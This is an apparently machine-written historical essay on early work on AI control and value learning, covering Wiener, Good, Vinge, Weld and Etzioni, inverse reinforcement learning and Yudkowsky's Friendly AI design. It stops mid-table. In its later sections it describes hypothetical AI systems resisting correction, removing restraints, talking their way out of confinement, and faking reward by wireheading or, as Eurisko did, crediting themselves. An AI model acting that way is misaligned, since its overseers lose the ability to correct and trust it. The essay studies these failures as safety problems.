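# How the control problem, value learning and alignment entered the study of advanced AI, 2000 to 2011

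## The problem before 2000 and the ideas needed to follow it

The control problem is how to ensure that a machine far more intelligent than its makers does what they intend. Value learning is one family of answers, in which the machine learns what people value and acts on its best estimate. "Alignment" is now the usual word for the wider aim of making a machine's objectives agree with those of its users, or of people generally. These terms became common mostly after 2010, but the first detailed proposals are older. Between about 2000 and 2011, a few authors in machine learning, decision analysis, philosophy and machine ethics, and at one small non-profit, worked out largely independently how a very capable machine might get goals that its makers would endorse. They started from a worry that was already half a century old and had led to many warnings but very little design work.

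### Wiener and Good

Alan Turing voiced the worry in 1951. He suggested that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people, and that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), doubted that anyone would know when to turn a machine off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that, contrary to common belief, machines can produce things their makers did not put into them. His evidence was game-playing programs, especially the checkers programs at IBM. Such a program scores each possible move by a weighted sum of features, such as pieces gained or mobility. It periodically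 stops playing, reviews its past games, and changes the weights to those that best fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had programmed it.

When a program revises its own strategy, its designer no longer has a working understanding of how it reaches its conclusions. If it also acts faster than people can follow, Wiener warned, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. The outcome then depends on the instructions given at the start. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. A machine built to fight a nuclear war would have to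 learn from war games, because it could hardly learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for victory in the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere once the machine is running, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

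Wiener did not explain how to become certain. The closest he came to a remedy in the article was to demand that human understanding of machines keep pace with their performance, and he gave reasons to think it would not. He was no more hopeful about obedience. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

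Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He seems never to have changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". But his reply doesn't address most of Wiener's argument. The bottle factory can ruin its owner without a will of its own, because the harm comes from the gap between the programmer's stated intention, which the factory carries out exactly, and what the owner wanted.

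I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, came to the subject through the idea of machines designing machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958 and which IBM printed the next year, he argued that a good enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion", after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he offered no method for doing so. He expected only a short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many, and he favoured work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that interval and let people adapt.

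Good came a little closer to the question of motives in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He wrote that machines with proper motivation could give useful political and economic advice. One objection was that a machine cannot have motives because it feels no pleasure or pain. Good replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives. He also saw that a selfish machine might be unwilling to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This would remove the reluctance but not the selfishness. He wanted there eventually to be a single such "oracle" under the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

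Later authors mostly quote Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition assumes the hard part, since a machine that would faithfully explain how to control it is already largely under control. Good's abstract is instead about a theory of how assemblies of neurons in the brain produce thought, and he opens it by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

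### Asimov's laws, and a first law for software

The best-known answer came from fiction. According to Roger Clarke's website, Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell formulated the Laws of Robotics in 1940. The laws first appeared in print in Asimov's story "Runaround". Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

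Asimov based his plots on the ways the laws go wrong. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* retells "Runaround", in which a robot sent to fetch selenium retreats from a dangerous gas to protect itself, returns to its errand as the threat recedes, and ends up going in circles. Its custodians free it only by risking their own lives, which triggers the first law. A more obvious defect of the laws as a specification is that they do not define "harm".

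In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to supply part of the definition. Their example was a "softbot", a software agent that plans and carries out commands on a computer. When told to bring disk use below 90%, the softbot does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up. Weld and Etzioni gave such an agent two kinds of standing instruction.

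The stronger is *dont-disturb*. If a condition C holds in the starting state of the world, W₀, then it must still hold in every later state Wⱼ that the plan passes through. The agent does not have to repair violations that it finds on arrival; it must only avoid adding new ones. For the softbot, C might be "every file either has a copy on tape or is still on the disk". Before the planner adds an action such as deleting a paper, it tests each effect of the action against C. Where it finds a threat, it has four options:

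- *disavow* the threat, if the supposed damage was already there at the start;
- *confront* it, if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition that the planner can make false;
- *evade* it, by making sure that C holds in some other way;
- *refuse* the action, and look for another plan.

The paper is on the disk, so the planner cannot disavow the harm by showing that the paper was already gone. It also cannot confront the harm by blocking a condition that deletion depends on, because deletion is unconditional. It must archive the paper to tape before deleting it, or refuse to delete it. If no safe plan exists, the agent should refuse the human's order.

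The weaker instruction, *restore*, makes the agent tidy up at the end, for instance by recompressing files it has uncompressed. *Dont-disturb* overrides a direct command, which in turn overrides *restore*.

Weld and Etzioni's design includes definitions and an algorithm, but it has clear limits. They assumed an agent that knows the whole state of the world, causes every change in it, and can predict each effect with certainty. They left open how much of a resource an agent may use up. They thought the second half of Asimov's first law, the duty to prevent harm, was "fraught with difficulties", because an agent might neglect useful work to watch for dangers it could avert. The method also relies on a person to write the constraints, so it protects only the files that someone has thought to list. It doesn't address Wiener's fear that nobody would think to state a condition until the machine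 had violated it.

### Vinge on confinement

People could also confine a machine without changing its goals. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed using physical barriers or rules to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their results safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of human affairs fail.

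Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against physical confinement. A person is locked in a house with limited access to outside data, and their captors think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This prisoner has only a faster human mind, and Vinge expected a qualitatively better mind to be even harder to confine. He also argued against built-in rules like Asimov's. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the dangerous machines.

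Neither argument is a proof. The first assumes that the masters act on advice they cannot check, and the second assumes that safety always reduces ability, for which Vinge gave no evidence. Still, they shifted attention from confining the machine to its goals. Vinge did not pursue this question far. He hoped that people could set favourable initial conditions, admitted that it might not be clear which conditions were right, and put more effort into an alternative, raising human intelligence with networks and better interfaces.

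Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call most thought on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative. That is a fair description of Good and Vinge, but much less fair of Weld and Etzioni, whose problem was that their method worked only in a narrow world.

### Agents, utility and reward

According to Burden et al., authors in the 2000s began to reason with the tools of decision theory, which AI research at large already used. Most of that reasoning relies on a few concepts.

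An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent is to prefer. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome will follow, it weighs each utility by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the *expected utility* of the action:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

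Suppose a program runs Wiener's bottle factory and must choose between full speed, which makes 100 crates a day, and half speed, which makes 50. There is a 30% chance that demand is high and every crate sells, and a 70% chance that only 40 sell. The owner counts one point for each crate sold and subtracts one for each left over.

| Action | High demand (30%) | Low demand (70%) | Expected utility |
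|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 40 − 60 = −20 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−20) = 16 |
| Half speed | 50 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 36 |

An agent with the owner's utility function chooses half speed. If the programmer instead writes a simpler function that gives one point per crate made, full speed scores 100 and half speed scores 50 regardless of demand, so the agent chooses full speed and fills the warehouse. It reasons just as well as before, and a smarter agent with the same function would only fill the warehouse more efficiently.

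Weld and Etzioni had considered utility functions but rejected them because they demanded too much computation. An agent that seeks the best plan may have to examine every plan, while one that only has to meet its constraints can stop at the first plan that meets them. More basically, general intelligence does not seem to require a utility function, since human beings, as Burden et al. point out, do not obviously maximise one.

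*Reinforcement learning* reaches a similar result by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, the *reward*, and it learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The *reward function* sets the reward for each situation or action. The *value function* is the program's estimate of the total future reward from a given situation. This estimate can differ sharply from the immediate reward. For example, running the line at full speed may bring a high reward today but leave the warehouse full, a situation with low value because the line must stand idle tomorrow. This technical sense of "value" is unrelated to human values, and readers of the later literature have to keep the two apart.

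Reward has to reach the program through some physical channel. Suppose an electronic counter at the end of the line reports the day's crates as reward. If the program can write 1,000 into the counter's memory, it gets ten times the reward of a day's work at full speed without producing any crates. This is called *wireheading*, after the science-fiction characters who stimulate their own pleasure centres through a wire. An agent whose utility function refers to the crates themselves gains nothing from a false count, provided that its model of the world distinguishes the crates from the count. Good had touched on the mechanism in 1959, when he suggested that an automaton could learn without outside help by "rewarding" itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences.

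### Where the work of the next decade appeared

None of these concepts determines where the numbers should come from, and the people who worked on that question after 2000 published in very different places.

According to Burden et al., Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Its name used the word "singularity", which Vinge's essay had popularized. Yudkowsky's design for what he called Friendly AI followed in 2001. Much of the debate about this work took place on SL4, a public mailing list named for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. No one refereed the posts. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote for academic readers.

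AAAI, the main American association for AI research, ran small symposia each spring and autumn in addition to the large conference where Weld and Etzioni had presented their paper. The symposia each had a single theme, such as safe learning agents in 2002 and machine ethics in 2005, and gave specialists a place to discuss unusual subjects.

The record of who read whom is patchy. Vinge quoted Good's definition at length and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good knew Wiener well enough to pass on a remark Wiener had made about the origins of artificial neurons. Weld and Etzioni cited Asimov and the planning literature, but not Wiener or Good. People around the Singularity Institute may have discovered Wiener late. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, treats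 the paper's overlap with the forum's themes as a striking find. One post is weak evidence about a whole community, but it is consistent with the lack of any clear line of influence from Wiener to the early proposals.

The machine-learning conferences were the furthest from all this. Their referees wanted algorithms and proofs, and a paper there could bear directly on Wiener's question without mentioning superhuman machines. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the researchers Weld and Etzioni credited with trying to make utility functions practical, was asking by 1998 how a program might infer a reward function from behaviour alone.

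## Inferring rewards from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2004

Inverse reinforcement learning means finding a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward function. Russell (1998) posed this as a research problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for that July's Conference on Computational Learning Theory. The observer has a record of what an agent did and a model of its surroundings, and must work out what the agent was trying to maximise.

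One of Russell's motives was scientific. A biologist who models a foraging bee as a reinforcement learner has to assume what the bee finds rewarding. The bee may weigh nectar, the obvious reward, against distance, time and danger, and no one can look up how much weight it gives each. People's rewards are even harder to specify. Russell's references range from bee foraging and the energy horses use at different gaits to economists' models of how firms hire.

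The other motive was practical, since it is often easier to demonstrate a skilled job to a program than to write down the job's reward function. The program could simply copy the demonstrator's policy (the rule that says which action to take in each situation), but a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with the point that a reward function transfers better. When a road closes, for example, a driver's usual turns no longer work, but a program that has inferred what the driver wanted from the journey can plan another route.

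### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. They modelled the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

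Suppose the observer knows all of this except the rewards, and also knows what the agent does in every state. Label the actions so that the agent's choice is always a₁. The other symbols are:

- R, the unknown list of rewards, one for each state;
- Pₐ, a table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after action a;
- V, the list of values, one for each state, if the agent keeps choosing a₁;
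- I, the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γPₐ₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal if, in every state, a₁ leads on average to next states at least as good as those any other action leads to. The present state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives this requirement as Pₐ₁V ≥ PₐV. Putting in the expression for V gives the condition on the rewards themselves:

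(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

The observed policy is optimal if and only if R satisfies the inequality in every state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, has students name an obvious reward that meets the condition. The answer is zero in every state. Multiplying the tables by a list of zeros always gives zero, and the condition only requires a result of at least zero. If the agent gains nothing whatever it does, it has no reason to act differently. Any constant reward also works, because every state then has the same value and it makes no difference where the agent goes.

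A small example shows how much room this leaves. A cat lives in two places, the kitchen (K) and the garden (G). At each step it can choose either place, including the one it is already in, and it always chooses the garden. Its moves never fail, so the condition comes down to V(G) ≥ V(K). Wherever the cat is now, it will be in the garden from the next step on, so the two values differ only by the reward at the present step:

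V(G) − V(K) = R(G) − R(K)

Every reward function that scores the garden at least as high as the kitchen therefore fits. The table shows a few examples, calculated with γ = 0.9. The last column shows what a cat with those rewards would do if someone built a balcony with a reward of 0.

| R(K) | R(G) | V(K) | V(G) | Fits? | Choice once there is a balcony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | yes | garden |
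| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | yes | garden |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no preference |
| −10 | −9 | −91 | −90 | yes | balcony |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | kitchen |

A cat that enjoys the garden and a cat that only dislikes it slightly less than the kitchen behave identically until a balcony is added. Watching them for longer before then would not distinguish them, because the observer already knows what each cat does in every state. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this ambiguity, but Russell had already recognised in 1998 that behaviour does not determine a unique reward.

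### Choosing among the rewards

To get a single answer, Ng and Russell added criteria. They looked for the reward under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the widest total margin across all states. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would widen every margin tenfold, so they capped the size of each reward. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, solves the resulting problem efficiently.

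In the cat's case, the margin is R(G) − R(K) in each of the two states. With a cap of 1 and any λ below 2, the method assigns a reward of 1 to the garden and −1 to the kitchen. With λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the method assigns zero everywhere. If the cat's real rewards are 1 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen, the inferred rewards still predict its present behaviour perfectly, but they include a dislike of the kitchen that the cat doesn't have. If somebody locks the garden, they wrongly predict that the cat will always leave the kitchen for the balcony, when it would be equally content in either.

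Ng and Russell called their criteria "natural heuristics". This seems right, because the criteria select a convenient reward, and nothing in the behaviour shows that this is the agent's own reward.

They also dealt with cases where a complete table is unavailable. For problems with infinitely many states, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state and searched for the weights. When the observer has only recorded trajectories (sequences of states the agent passed through), their program starts with a guessed reward and computes the best policy for it. It then searches for weights under which the recorded behaviour earns more reward than every policy computed so far, and repeats the process with the new reward.

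Their test problems were small. In a five-by-five grid, an agent whose moves were unreliable had to reach a corner that carried a reward, and the method recovered a reward close to the true one. They also used "mountain car", a standard problem in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, and recovered the main shape of its reward. In a continuous version of the grid, they gave the program only sampled trajectories. The policy it computed from its inferred reward differed from the original policy in a small share of states but earned about as much true reward.

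These results are encouraging for a first paper, but the tests were easy. Ng and Russell had written the true rewards themselves, so they could check the answers, and the demonstrators behaved optimally. The grid's reward was also zero almost everywhere, and the penalty favours rewards of that kind. Researchers studying human behaviour have none of these advantages, and if they assume that a person always acts optimally, they will interpret the person's mistakes as preferences.

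### Apprenticeship learning

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, both by then at Stanford, found a way to get useful behaviour without resolving the ambiguity. They started from highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane and much else. Though both were competent drivers, they did not believe they could write down the weights. They remarked that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps personal happiness, which is easy to say in English and very hard to express as a function of the car's position. Abbeel and Ng wrote that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the program behaves as intended.

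They assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or which lane it is in. In symbols, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists the unknown weights. For any policy π, its *feature expectations* μ(π) are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗφ(sₜ) ]

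The policy's total expected reward is then w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the two earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If they are within a distance ε, the expected rewards differ by at most ε, provided the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. A program that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore doesn't need to recover the expert's weights.

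The algorithm gets there step by step:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. Add it to the list and go back to step 2.

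Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the loop in terms of a classifier and a learner. The classifier distinguishes the expert's strategy from every strategy tried so far, and the learner searches for one that the classifier will label as the expert's. The weights serve to make this distinction, and Abbeel and Ng stated explicitly that these weights need not be the expert's real ones.

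When the loop stops, the designer has a list of policies. A person can inspect them and choose one, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's. Mathematically, such a mixture counts as a success even if no single run resembles the expert's behaviour. For example, a reckless driving policy and a very cautious one, mixed in the right proportions, reproduce a middling driver's collision rate, but each journey is either reckless or very cautious.

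Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, k. They also showed how many demonstrations, m, are enough to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The bound is about 19,000 demonstrations for 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence, and an allowed loss of a tenth of the greatest possible total reward. This is a worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer.

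The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with simpler ones, including a program that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before and otherwise moved at random. Their method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. This is evidence for Russell's practical motive, since a few numbers describing the rewards also applied to squares the expert had never visited.

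In the second experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road to avoid a crash. The program used 15 features covering the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. It ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person then chose a policy from the list it produced. The collision figures below are feature expectations, which are roughly shares of driving time.

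| Style demonstrated | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, program | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

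Abbeel and Ng judged that the program reproduced every style. The weights mostly make sense, since they are negative for the careful drivers and clearly positive for those trying to hit other cars. But Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the results against, so they relied on the feature totals and on how the driving looked.

The experiment also shows that such a machine would adopt the values of whoever is driving, since the program learned to cause crashes as readily as to avoid them. It could learn only about what the features recorded. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward contains something the features leave out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the omission. Their simulator had no pedestrians and no feature for them. On a real street that omission could be very large, and someone would have to notice it before the program could learn anything about pedestrians.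 Weld and Etzioni's softbot, with its hand-written constraints, had much the same limitation.

Russell wanted rewards because a reward function still applies when the world changes. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is in some tension with this, because it covers performance only in the world of the demonstrations, and they obtained it by giving up the claim to have found the real reward. Two sets of weights can produce equally good driving on the same highway but different driving on a road with a new kind of hazard.

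### Asking people directly

Another Stanford group approached the problem through decision analysis, the use of utility theory to advise people on real choices. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing. The two available tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome both raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate test raised it more. Doctors commonly recommended testing to all women over 35, but the group's analysis showed that the best choice depended heavily on how each woman regarded the possible outcomes.

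The usual way to measure a patient's utilities is the *standard gamble*. An interviewer asks whether she would prefer a guaranteed outcome or a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Her utility for the guaranteed outcome is the value of p at which she has no preference between the two. The prenatal problem had more than 70 realistic outcomes, and each needed its own sequence of questions. People tire, and many give inconsistent answers.

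Chajewska and colleagues' program keeps a probability distribution over the utility functions a patient might have, rather than trying to find the exact one. The initial distribution comes from databases of earlier patients' answers. The program recommends the option that is best on average under the distribution, and asks the question whose answer would most improve that recommendation. It stops asking questions when the patient can expect to lose very little by following its current advice.

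For example, suppose a patient can have a treatment with a certain outcome or a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome (utility 1) and a 40% chance of the worst (utility 0). Her utility for the certain outcome is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. The gamble is worth 0.6, and the program recommends it. It could first ask whether her utility for the certain outcome is above 0.6:

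- There is a 40% chance that she answers yes. Her average utility for the certain outcome is then 0.8, and the program switches to it.
- There is a 60% chance that she answers no, and the program keeps the gamble, worth 0.6.

The expected result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. Her exact utility is still uncertain, but another question would be useless because no answer could change the program's advice. The group proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most useful dividing line always falls where two strategies are equally good, as they are at 0.6 here.

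In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) then used an agent's observed choices, rather than questions, to learn its utility function. Their method was close to inverse reinforcement learning, but it used decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. Each branch of a decision tree is a possible choice or chance event.

Keeping a distribution over possible rewards handles ambiguity better than choosing a single reward by its margin. If the observer of the cat had kept every reward that fit the evidence, the observer could have seen, when the balcony arrived, that the evidence gave no clear answer, and looked for more. The approach still depends on its starting distribution, and it may give confident bad advice to a patient unlike anyone in the database. Even so, a program that acts on its best estimate of someone's utilities,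 and asks when the answer matters, is close to the "value learners" that later authors proposed for far more capable machines.

### What the authors wanted it for

None of these researchers presented the work as a way to control advanced AI. Russell's stated aims concerned animals, people and useful programs. Ng and Russell proposed using inverse reinforcement learning to acquire skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and to discover what a natural system optimises. Abbeel and Ng did not mention superhuman machines, and the only dangers they described were simulated traffic accidents. Chajewska and her colleagues wanted to avoid recommendations that didn't suit the patient.

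These papers are therefore not early replies to Wiener. Russell made that connection only later, when he took up the phrase "value alignment". But their methods still bear on Wiener's demand for certainty about the purpose put into the machine. The results show that a program can learn a purpose nobody has managed to write down, but also that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not determine what their purpose was. This ambiguity matters more for a very capable machine, which could bring about situations unlike anything in the demonstrations, where rewards that had fitted equally well would lead to different actions.

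The techniques worked well in the practical uses their inventors had in mind. Arora and Doshi say helicopter flight was the first application to draw wide attention. Researchers had a program learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used those preferences in reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Others used the techniques to predict taxi drivers' routes and pedestrians' movements.

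Researchers are still modelling bees. *MAYA*, the system in *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025), imitates bees' successive choices between two arms of a maze. It combines several simple trial-and-error strategies and limits their memory, because insects decide from a short history of actions and rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports that inverse reinforcement learning is widely used in autonomous driving and robotics. It adds that most current formulations allow only approximate solutions, and that the usual methods may take many steps to reach one or may never converge.

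## Creating Friendly AI, 2001: a goal the machine holds as uncertain

Ng and Russell had shown that a program can infer the wrong reward even from perfect observation of an agent. With the programs they had in mind, someone could notice the mistake and start again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute, was thinking about a machine that might prevent such a correction. A machine with the wrong goal has a reason to do so, because a corrected version would do less to achieve that goal. He proposed that the machine treat its goal as a hypothesis, which its programmers could support or undermine with evidence.

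*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length document that the institute published on 15 June 2001, sets out the design. Yudkowsky coined the name "Friendly AI" and had been using it since at least September 2000. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft in April 2001 and reminded readers that he had interrupted a longer paper, about programming a superhuman AI, to write a small subpaper on Friendly AI. The subpaper was now more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

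A machine is "Friendly", with a capital F, if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term does not imply that the machine feels anything like human friendship. It covers any AI that can make plans in the real world, however advanced it is.

### What the design may not rely on

Yudkowsky planned for a demanding case, much as an engineer designing a toll bridge assumes far more traffic than the accountant does, because the engineer fears a weak bridge and the accountant fears a shortfall in tolls. He assumed a machine that rewrites its own code, goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, can hide its thoughts if it tries, and soon has technology that frees it from any need to cooperate with people. He also thought this the most likely course of events, but he meant the design to work under these assumptions whether or not they were likely.

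These assumptions exclude most of the obvious safety measures. Safety can't depend on the machine's limited intelligence, because those limits won't last, or on false beliefs, because a smarter machine will find them out. It can't depend on force either, because a machine that can alter any byte of its own memory can remove any restraint it doesn't want. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote. In 2002 he also used role-played trials to argue against relying on confinement.

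Yudkowsky also assumed that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes, so he wanted a machine that would end up with the right goal even if they had all got it wrong. Weld and Etzioni's softbot, by contrast, was safe only if a person had written the right constraints.

He therefore spent little effort specifying the right goal. His working answer was "volition-based Friendliness", which meant preventing pain, death and interference that people have not chosen, and otherwise trying to do what they ask. He thought ordinary AI research would have to work out how a machine could learn such a goal anyway, because a machine that couldn't learn well would not be dangerous. The remaining problem, which he called the problem of structure, was to make the machine *want* to learn the goal and keep wanting to while it rewrote itself.

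### One supergoal

A *supergoal* is something the machine values for its own sake, while a *subgoal* has value only because the machine predicts that it will lead to a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, so every other aim has to be a subgoal of it.

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a failure in which an AI pursues a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal it was supposed to serve. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. The paper gives two ways this could happen. The AI might not look far enough ahead, in which case quick checks, such as estimating how many grams of matter a plan affects, could tell it which plans to examine further. Or the programmers might have made the proof itself the supergoal. They wanted the proof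 only so that people could have it, but because they left that out of the AI's goals, the AI had no reason to spare the people.

His rule was that the programmers must never make something they want as a means into an end for the machine. Suppose they would like a young AI to concentrate on improving itself rather than on helping the few people within reach. They should identify their reason, that a more capable Friendly AI could help far more people, and give the machine that reason instead of making self-improvement a second supergoal.

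In this scheme, a machine drops a subgoal when the reason for it disappears. Yudkowsky imagined a machine whose goal is a loud noise. During a thunderstorm, it observes that flashes come before noises and guesses that flashes cause them. It is 80% confident in this guess, and expects that if the guess is right, a flash will bring a noise 95% of the time. If a noise is worth 100 points, making a flash with its monitor has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 points, against a penalty of 1 point. The machine flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Its confidence falls to 17%, and after a second silence to about 1%. The expected value of a flash is then slightly below the penalty, so the machine stops. A system that spread value along any association, rather than only from effects to their predicted causes, would come to value flashes themselves and keep making them.

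The same rule was Yudkowsky's answer to wireheading. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had met a case of it in Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that discovered new rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. One rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture turned up. Lenat stopped this by preventing the program from changing part of its code. Yudkowsky thought that such a restriction would work only early in the machine's development. For lasting protection, he wanted the machine to judge every change to itself, including changes to its goal system, by how much Friendliness it predicted would follow. As with the false crate count in the bottle factory, raising a number in memory would then gain it nothing, provided that it learned to distinguish the number from what it measured before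 it acquired the power to cheat.

### The programmer's word as evidence

A machine early in its development will not work out on its own why many useful habits serve its supergoal. The programmers can tell it that a habit is useful, in a statement Yudkowsky called an *affirmation*. The machine treats the affirmation like any other observation, estimating how likely the programmer would be to say it if it were true and if it were false.

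His example was the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. The machine starts out thinking this only 10% likely. Out of 100,000 ways the world might be, it expects the following:

| | Programmer says it does | Programmer says it doesn't | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity leads to discoveries | 9,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Curiosity doesn't lead to discoveries | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 |

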